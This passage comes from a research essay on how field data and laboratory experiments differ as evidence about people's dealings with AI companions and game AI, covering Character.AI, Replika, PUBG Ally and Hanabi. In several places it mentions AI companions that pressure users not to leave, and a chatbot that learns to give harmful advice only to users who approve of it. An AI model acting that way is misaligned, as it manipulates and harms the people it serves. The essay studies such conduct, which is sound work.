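False ages would be a serious problem. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* reports that Character.AI's enforcement is weak and that minors still get in. If 40% of the 17-year-olds kept their access by lying, and losing it raised the wellbeing of the other 60% by 0.20 points, the average for the whole group would rise by only 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12 points. Researchers could correct for this if they knew how many had kept access, but teenagers who had lied to the company might also lie in a survey. Others may have moved to a different companion app, and for them the study would measure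 the effect of switching rather than stopping.

The only evidence so far is users' own accounts. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), some users supported stronger protection for minors but objected to a sudden and total restriction, because it took away something that helped them cope. They wanted time to adjust and alternatives. These accounts show that some people experienced the restriction as a loss, but not how many did.

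If Character.AI finds no buyer, adults will lose their characters too. If researchers surveyed its users now, along with users of another companion app, they would have measurements from before any closure and a comparison group for afterwards.

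## How the cases compare with laboratory studies

Most evidence on consumer AI comes from records that companies or users made for other reasons. In a survey of Character.AI's users before a possible closure, outsiders would instead have planned the measurements in advance.

| Case | What the evidence records | Who is missing | Random assignment | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creatures, Black & White, AIBO | Forum posts, tips, an online dispute | Owners who never posted | None | Anyone who reads the forums |
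| OpenAI Five's public games | 7,257 competitive games | People with no interest in testing it | None | OpenAI |
| Cicero | 40 league games, then 24 with paid players | Almost everyone outside the Diplomacy hobby | None between human and AI partners | Meta, then independent researchers |
| PUBG's unlabelled bots | 36 weeks of play by 3,798 people | Console players | None (natural experiment) | The developer, with a sample in researchers' hands |
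| PUBG Ally | About 40,000 test matches, surveys | People who dislike talking to an AI | Some A/B tests | KRAFTON |
| Tay, Darth Vader, Where Winds Meet | Clips, posts, press reports | People whose attempts failed or who posted nothing | None | Microsoft, Epic and Everstone |
| XiaoIce, Chai | Chat length, and for Chai also return visits | People who had already left | Chai only | The companies |
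| Replika, GPT-4o | Posts before and after a change, surveys | People who left quietly or didn't mind | Only in experiments with imagined updates | Posts are public, but Luka and OpenAI hold the logs |
| Character.AI | Surveys and donated chats | Minors, and people who kept their chats private | None | Researchers, while the company holds the logs |

Chai, KRAFTON, Meta and OpenAI randomly assigned people to different versions of a product, but each company decided what to measure and what to publish. Independent researchers studied ordinary users of AIBO, Replika and Character.AI, but could not assign them to different conditions. None of these cases was a randomised test in ordinary use where outsiders chose which outcomes to measure.

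### Games and companion apps

In both games and companion apps, the easiest figures to count were a poor guide to what people valued. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of its competitive public games, but its win rate did not measure whether it was a good teammate. KRAFTON's weighted score ranked versions of PUBG Ally differently from how players ranked them. Of the Chai reward models, the one that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. People also responded socially to partners they knew were programs. AIBO's owners wrote about its mental states, and Replika's users comforted their companions about the new filter.

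Selection bias is harder to handle in companion apps than in games. People who install PUBG differ from others in their hardware and their taste for shooting games, which may have little to do with whether they follow a teammate's suggestion. But some people install a companion app because they are lonely, and loneliness is also the outcome researchers want to measure.

A game also gives quicker feedback than an AI companion does. A match ends with a result, and after a few matches players can rank their teammates. A relationship with a companion has no score, and any effect on someone's friendships may take a year to appear.

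Press reports also cover misbehaviour in games better than misbehaviour by AI companions. Players who got Darth Vader to swear posted the clips the same morning, because an audience was part of the fun. Someone whose AI companion begs them not to leave has less reason to publish the conversation, so researchers usually need donated chats or a simulated user to find out what companions write.

A study run in a commercial game is a laboratory study, not field evidence, if researchers recruit the players and set the task. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) reviews 54 experiments on human-AI teams, 17 of which took place in commercial game environments, including three in Rocket League. Comparisons can also go wrong because researchers use the same word for different things. *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (2026) points out that a "team" may be one person taking advice from an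 AI or a whole hospital unit, and that "trust" may refer to the AI, to human colleagues or to the institution that runs the system. Likewise, a PUBG player who trusts Ally to watch a door and a Replika user who trusts a companion with a secret are doing different things, so an average of the two would mean very little.

### Rare behaviour, long use and real attachment

Field data are much better for finding rare behaviour. Suppose that one user in 1,000 does a particular thing. The chance of seeing it at least once among 100 participants is

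1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095, or about 10%.

At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the expected number of cases among 40,000 people is 40. A laboratory would need about 3,000 participants for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Forty cases are also enough for a rough estimate of how common the behaviour is. The count would usually vary between about 28 and 52 by chance alone, so researchers could estimate the rate at roughly 0.7 to 1.3 per 1,000.

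Most laboratory studies of cooperation with AI are far too small to detect rare patterns. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), 23 people played 24 games of cooperative trivia with AI agents, and the researchers acknowledge this limitation. In OpenAI's public contest, only 29 of 3,193 teams beat OpenAI Five, so a laboratory that tested 20 similar teams would have had about a one in six chance of including a winner.

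However, someone still has to find the 40 cases among 40,000 people. Suppose a program detects all of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the other 39,960. It will flag about 440 people, and only about 9% of them will be real cases. The programs that classified Replika posts had this problem to a lesser degree. Large logs therefore need checking by hand, and such checks are easier in a laboratory that records every session.

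Another advantage of field data is that they cover long use. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* distinguishes how closely a person and an AI work together on one task from how far they become part of each other's routines over many tasks. It offers a questionnaire for each, which the researchers tested in three studies with 409 people. The first measures how cooperative the partner was in a single interaction, and the second measures the sense of being a team. People can answer the second after one session, but the researchers expect it to be most informative once a partnership has a history. Customers have such a history, unlike most laboratory participants, who have just met their AI partner.

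Attachment also takes time to form, and researchers cannot reasonably give people an AI romantic partner for two years and then take it away. Luka came close to doing this when it changed Replika, but it did not collect the measurements that would have made the episode most useful.

### Survivors, silent updates and company secrets

The people still using a product can be very unrepresentative of everyone who tried it. Suppose that 40% of the people who try a companion app like it. If 60% of them return the next month, compared with 10% of the rest, then 80% of the returning users will be people who liked it.

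People who like it: 4,000 × 0.60 = 2,400 return

Everyone else: 6,000 × 0.10 = 600 return

Approval among those who remain: 2,400 / 3,000 = 80%

A survey inside the app would show twice the true level of approval, and the result could improve even when the product got worse. If an update drove away half of the 600 who returned without liking the app, and nobody came to like it more, measured approval would still rise to 2,400 / 2,700, or about 89%.

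The company could avoid this error by surveying a random sample of the original 10,000. Laboratory studies also lose participants, but the researchers have a list of everyone who started and can compare those who left with those who stayed.

Unannounced updates also mean that a single log may cover several versions of a product. Epic changed Darth Vader's replies within hours of his release, and Luka may have adjusted Replika's filters several times after February 2023. Laboratory researchers can usually keep the same version of the AI throughout a study and record its settings, although those who rent a company's model depend on the company not to change it.

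Companies also decide which results outsiders see. List (2026), in *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*, notes that companies such as Google, Meta, Amazon and Netflix now run thousands of experiments on their customers. Suppose a company tests 20 changes that have no effect, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The chance that at least one appears to work is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the company publishes only that result, readers cannot know about the other 19 tests.

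The most natural records come from people who don't know they are being studied, which raises a question of consent. Cicero's opponents never agreed to negotiate with a machine. Asking permission is fairer, but some people refuse and others change how they behave. Companion chats are particularly sensitive because they contain secrets about friends and relatives who never used the app. OpenAI partly avoided this problem by having a language model classify conversations without anyone reading them, but this also made the labels harder to check.

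Finally, an act in a game may not mean what it would mean elsewhere. A Diplomacy player who betrays an ally has followed the rules, and someone who tricks a character in Where Winds Meet may see it as solving a puzzle. Such behaviour is useful evidence about how people find weaknesses in an AI, but poor evidence about whether they would cheat an AI acting for a real person. Paid laboratory games can have the same problem if participants see them as a contest for points.

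### Hanabi on a public site and in a study

Few studies compare ordinary play directly with play in an experiment. One that comes close uses Hanabi, a card game in which players cannot see their own cards. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) compares human pairs on the public site hanab.live with people who had played with AI partners in an earlier study. It examines how much people read into a hint beyond its literal content. For instance, experienced players might assume that a partner hints only at cards worth playing.

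Their measure compares two failure rates:

convention gap = failures expected from the literal hints and visible cards − actual failures

In one of their examples, the hints show that a card is red or blue and numbered 2 to 5. Given the cards already visible, eight possibilities remain, and three can be played successfully. A player who played the card on this information alone would expect to fail 62.5% of the time. If players in such positions failed 10% of the time, the gap would be 52.5 percentage points, and the partner's choice of hints would probably have conveyed extra information.

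| Who played the cards | Expected failures | Actual failures | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans with human partners, public site | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.2 |
| Humans with AI partners, earlier study | 39.1% | 22.7% | 16.4 |
| AIs with AI partners, simulated | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

The gap was about 10 points smaller with AI partners, but the partner may not explain the difference because the platform and the players also changed, as Fukushima and colleagues acknowledge. The public site's community publishes a system of conventions, so its players probably used them more than casual players would. In the earlier study, the typical participant played two games, and two of the 228 participants supplied 53% of the plays. Giving every participant equal weight reduces the gap with AI partners to 14.6 points.

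The comparison within the earlier study is more reliable, because a program randomly chose one of three AI partners for each game. With an AI called Full, which reasons about what a hint is meant to achieve, the gap was 24.1 points and 14.4% of people's plays failed. With Outer, which does not reason this way, the gap was 6.2 points and 34.4% of plays failed. The results therefore differed more between these two AIs than between the public site and the study. A study that tested only Outer would have made human-AI cooperation look much worse.

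When people with AI partners played a card that no hint had pointed to, they failed 84.3% of the time, more than the 72.2% expected from the literal information. Human pairs failed on such plays 22.3% of the time, against an expected 68.5%. The people with AI partners may have relied on conventions that the AI did not share, but the gap alone is not enough to establish this.

The public games also needed a lot of cleaning. Fukushima and colleagues began with the 1,500 most recent suitable games. They dropped 25 that their program could not replay and 420 that had not finished, which left 1,055. They then removed 457 in which a known bot had played at least one card, as well as games with accounts that looked like bots, which left 425. Researchers who study human cooperation with data from a public site may first have to identify the bots.

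### Frustration that a questionnaire missed

A laboratory study of Overcooked 2 shows how much a result can depend on whether researchers watch people or ask them. In *Beyond Competitive Gaming* (Senthil Nathan, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 23 people played six levels with a human stranger who was secretly working for the researchers. This teammate made no mistakes with some participants and failed on purpose with the others, at a rate that rose from a quarter of tasks to two-thirds by the end.

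| Average per participant | Competent teammate | Incompetent teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Frustration score on a questionnaire | 25.4 | 30.0 |
| Observed signs of frustration with the game's challenges | 7.9 | 25 |
| Observed moments of working out a strategy | 40.6 | 25.7 |

The questionnaire showed only a small difference between the groups, which could easily be due to chance. Observers who watched the recordings counted about three times as many signs of frustration among people with the incompetent teammate, so the questionnaire missed most of the difference. Senthil Nathan and colleagues overstate this when they write that these behaviours were completely absent from the self-reports, since people in both groups reported some frustration.

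Senthil Nathan and colleagues attribute the mismatch between the questionnaire and the observations to different definitions of frustration. The questionnaire asked how insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed people had felt, while the observers looked for frustration that came from not knowing how to complete a challenge. A failing teammate creates more such moments, but people can be confused by a party game without being upset, so the mismatch does not mean that they hid their feelings. The observations were also imperfect, because the two raters initially agreed only moderately and some participants said they had been polite to the stranger despite feeling frustrated.

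The researchers had planned a third measure, brain activity recorded by a sensor in the ear. They discarded this data because the signal was too poor in 15 of the 23 recordings.

Developers of AI teammates likewise need both logs and surveys, because trouble that shows up in a log may not have bothered the player.

### Does behaviour in the laboratory carry over?

Economists have argued about this since well before the current generation of AI. Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, identify five influences on behaviour that may differ between the laboratory and ordinary life: moral concerns, scrutiny by others, context, who takes part, and the size of the stakes. They model a choice as a sum of two parts:

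value of an action = its moral value to the person + its effect on their wealth

The moral part depends on the harm to others, the social norm against the action and how closely anyone is watching. Laboratory participants know that a researcher is watching, so the model predicts that they will usually behave better than they would unobserved.

List's earlier experiments with sports card dealers support this. In the laboratory, dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more money, even though they didn't have to. List then sent buyers to dealers at a card show, without telling the dealers it was an experiment. There, higher offers brought better cards only when buyers could have the quality checked and might come back.

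Privacy can have a similar effect. In one experiment, people could give a stranger part of $10. Under ordinary conditions, 46% (22 of 48) gave at least $3. When the researchers could not tell who had given what, 16% (12 of 77) did. Levitt and List note that other experiments cast doubt on this result. People can also give a smaller share when the sum is larger. In a similar game, raising the total from $10 to $100 reduced the median gift from 40% to 20%.

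Laboratory studies may underestimate how readily people exploit an AI. Most people in the Trust game exploited a cooperative AI for an extra 60 cents, even though they knew researchers would see their choice. With more money and no observer, the share might be higher. But laboratory studies can also overestimate exploitation, since a player who has spent weeks with a character may treat it better than a stranger would.

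*The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments* (Kessler and Vesterlund, 2015) summarises a reply to Levitt and List by another economist, Colin Camerer. He argued that the five influences make less difference than Levitt and List suggest, and that researchers can redesign an experiment to resemble the setting they care about. He saw no evidence that such experiments fail to match that setting. He also argued that an experiment needs to predict behaviour in a particular setting only if it is meant to inform policy, not if its purpose is to understand general principles.

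Kessler and Vesterlund disagree with that last step, because a general principle should also hold outside the laboratory. But they think critics often ask too much of experiments. Most experiments are meant to show the direction of an effect, such as whether a change makes people cooperate more or less, and few experimenters expect its size to be the same elsewhere. Levitt and List accept that the direction will often carry over, so the two sides disagree less than they appear to.

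Research on AI partners does not always meet even this lower standard. American participants were more willing to exploit AI than humans, but Japanese participants were not, and conversation can remove the difference. Levitt and List describe similar variation in studies of 15 small communities, where people played almost identical games very differently. The Orma of Kenya, for example, gave generously in one game because it reminded them of their custom of paying jointly for schools and roads.

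Developers also sometimes need to know the size of an effect, not just its direction. A chatbot that seriously harms one user in 1,000 calls for a different response from one that seriously harms one in a million.

Where researchers have run matching experiments in the laboratory and the field, the results have tended to agree. Coppock and Green (2014), in *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, found a rank correlation of 0.73 across a set of social science experiments. A correlation of 1 would mean the effects fell in the same order of size in both settings, which could happen even if every effect were half as large in the field. The figure therefore supports the argument about direction more than any claim about size. Coppock and Green warn that the haphazard way researchers choose what to compare may distort it. Al-Ubaydli and List, in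 *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, think strong conclusions will require more field experiments that connect the laboratory with the settings of interest.

In his 2026 paper, List defends laboratory experiments against economists who now dismiss them. He cites research in which study design and choice of analysis affected the results more than differences between groups of participants did. If the same is true of AI studies, recruiting a more representative sample for the usual ten-minute chat will do little to explain why trials of AI companions disagree. Researchers would learn more by varying how long people chat, what they chat about and what the comparison group does.

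### Which method suits each alignment question

Laboratory studies are better suited to testing how an AI infers what its partner wants, because researchers need to know the right answer to check the inference. In Hanabi, a program can calculate exactly what the literal hints imply, and in the Overcooked study the experimenters specified the player's dislike of onions themselves. Products are more useful for finding out what people want and how they express it, as KRAFTON did in its internet cafés. Luo and colleagues list validated player models among the less established parts of game AI, so researchers could usefully run laboratory tests of what companies believe they have learned about their customers.

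Live A/B tests are the best way to learn what happens when developers train an AI on users' reactions, if someone also measures another outcome. Meta's engagement tests could detect a chatbot that drove people away, but not one that people regretted talking to. Simulations can reveal some dangers before a product's release, such as a chatbot that learns to give harmful advice only to the few users who approve of it.

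The best way for a company to learn how people exploit an AI is to let thousands of people try and to record both the failed and the successful attempts, as OpenAI did with Dota 2. Testing whether people exploit AI more readily than they exploit one another, however, requires human and AI partners in the same situation. The Trust game provides that comparison, and the Cicero study came fairly close, but the clips of Darth Vader include no human partner.

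Studying attachment and trust requires different methods at different timescales. Randomised trials have shown fairly convincingly that a few weeks of short daily chats have little average effect on loneliness. Only field data cover people who have spent years with an AI companion or talk to one for hours a day, and researchers cannot yet use those data to separate the effects of heavy use from its causes.

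Almost all the evidence on what makes a system hard to withdraw comes from products, because laboratory studies have no subscribers, revenue or organised protests. Experiments can still help separate the possible reasons for distress, as one did after Replika's update by using a companion that turned cold.

### Designs that combine the two

A company could run an independent A/B test by randomly assigning its users to versions of a product and letting outside researchers choose beforehand which outcomes to measure and publish the results whatever they are. Only a live product has enough users to test for rare harm. Suppose a new version doubles the rate of a serious harm from one to two users in 1,000. A test would need about 23,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this. With groups of 10,000, the minimum in Chai's retention tests, it would miss the increase more than half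 the time. Deliberately exposing people to a suspected harm would be wrong, but a company that intends to release a change anyway puts fewer people at risk by starting with a random minority.

Outsiders can run a weaker version without the company's help by randomising what people do instead of what the product does. List describes an experiment that featured in the US government's antitrust case against Meta. When Facebook and Instagram became more costly to use, people turned to TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat. The judge considered this the best evidence of which apps people see as alternatives. Researchers could similarly pay a random half of a group of companion users to stop using their companions for a month. This would measure the effect of a voluntary break, which may be easier to bear than a companion's sudden disappearance.

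Donated chats show what people and chatbots actually write, but a low donation rate leaves a lot of uncertainty. In the 2025 survey of Character.AI users, 237 of 1,131 participants donated chats, and about 220 of those donors included at least one companionship-oriented chat. If none of the other 894 participants had such chats, about 19% of all participants would have had them. If all 894 did, the share would be at least 98%. Researchers could narrow this range by paying donors more, by removing names on the donor's own device, and by asking for all chats from a few randomly chosen days, which would also stop donors from leaving out embarrassing conversations.

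Researchers who study a product change can register their analysis plan before they see the data, including the comparison group, the outcome and the period. This matters because reasonable choices can give very different answers. In the study of PUBG's bots, the estimated increase in games played was more than four times as large with one method as with another. List cites an analysis of thousands of statistical tests in 25 journals, which found that selective reporting was considerably worse in studies of naturally occurring data.

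It is hard for researchers to register a plan for studying a change they don't know is coming. They could survey the same random sample of users of several companion apps every month, and register a plan that applies to whichever app changes first. If a company then altered its product without notice, as Luka did, the researchers would already have earlier measurements and a comparison group.

The research on goodbyes is a good model for testing patterns first seen in use, because it measured emotional pressure in real companion apps and then tested its effects in randomised experiments. Researchers could extend the Hanabi comparison in the same way by inviting players from the public site and randomly giving them a human or an AI partner there, with the same rules and interface. Any difference would then come from the partner, including what players believed about it, and not from the site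 or its community.

Other groups would need to repeat such experiments with different people and newer AI, which is slow if each group has to build its own software. *Pairit* (2026) presents a platform on which researchers can share the complete set-up of a live experiment with people and AI, so that other laboratories can rerun it. The platform's developers, who co-founded the company that maintains it, are now opening a test version to outside laboratories. They say it is not yet clear whether researchers will reuse one another's experiments as routinely as they reuse survey questions.
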